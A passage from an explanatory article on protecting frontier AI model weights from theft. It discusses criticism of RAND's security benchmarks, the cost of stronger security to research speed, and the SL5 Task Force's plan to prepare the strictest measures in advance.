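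Critics of security standards often say that a company can comply with them without being secure. It could, for example, adopt all 262 controls and still leave an old checkpoint on a forgotten server. RAND warned in 2024 that a detailed framework can draw attention away from an organisation's particular needs, and its announcement said that the benchmarks "should not be seen as requirements". A shared list is still useful for finding what a company lacks, although completing it proves little. If every company defines good security for itself, neither customers nor governments can compare them. RAND has since studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce their security standards, to find out how such rules can improve security as well as compliance.

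The objection most likely to influence companies is that security slows research. Rosen told the Financial Times that better protection would mean isolating systems, controlling suppliers and restricting what employees can see, all of which could slow development. Mozilla estimates that the best closed models lead the best open ones by four months, and Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is more than a third of that. But if a competitor stole the weights, the company would lose its whole lead at once.

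Nevo proposes preparing the strictest measures now without necessarily using them. The government and the companies would develop the chips, buildings and vetting procedures, and the companies could keep working as before until a model became important enough to need SL5. Nevo argues that this preparation doesn't in itself slow research. The SL5 Task Force has adopted the same plan.

The plan depends on someone recognising early enough that a model needs SL5. Even if everything is ready, the Task Force allows six months for the change, which is longer than the lead the company is trying to protect. A company that waits until it is sure will have to stop using the model for those months or keep it on machines that a determined state could break into.
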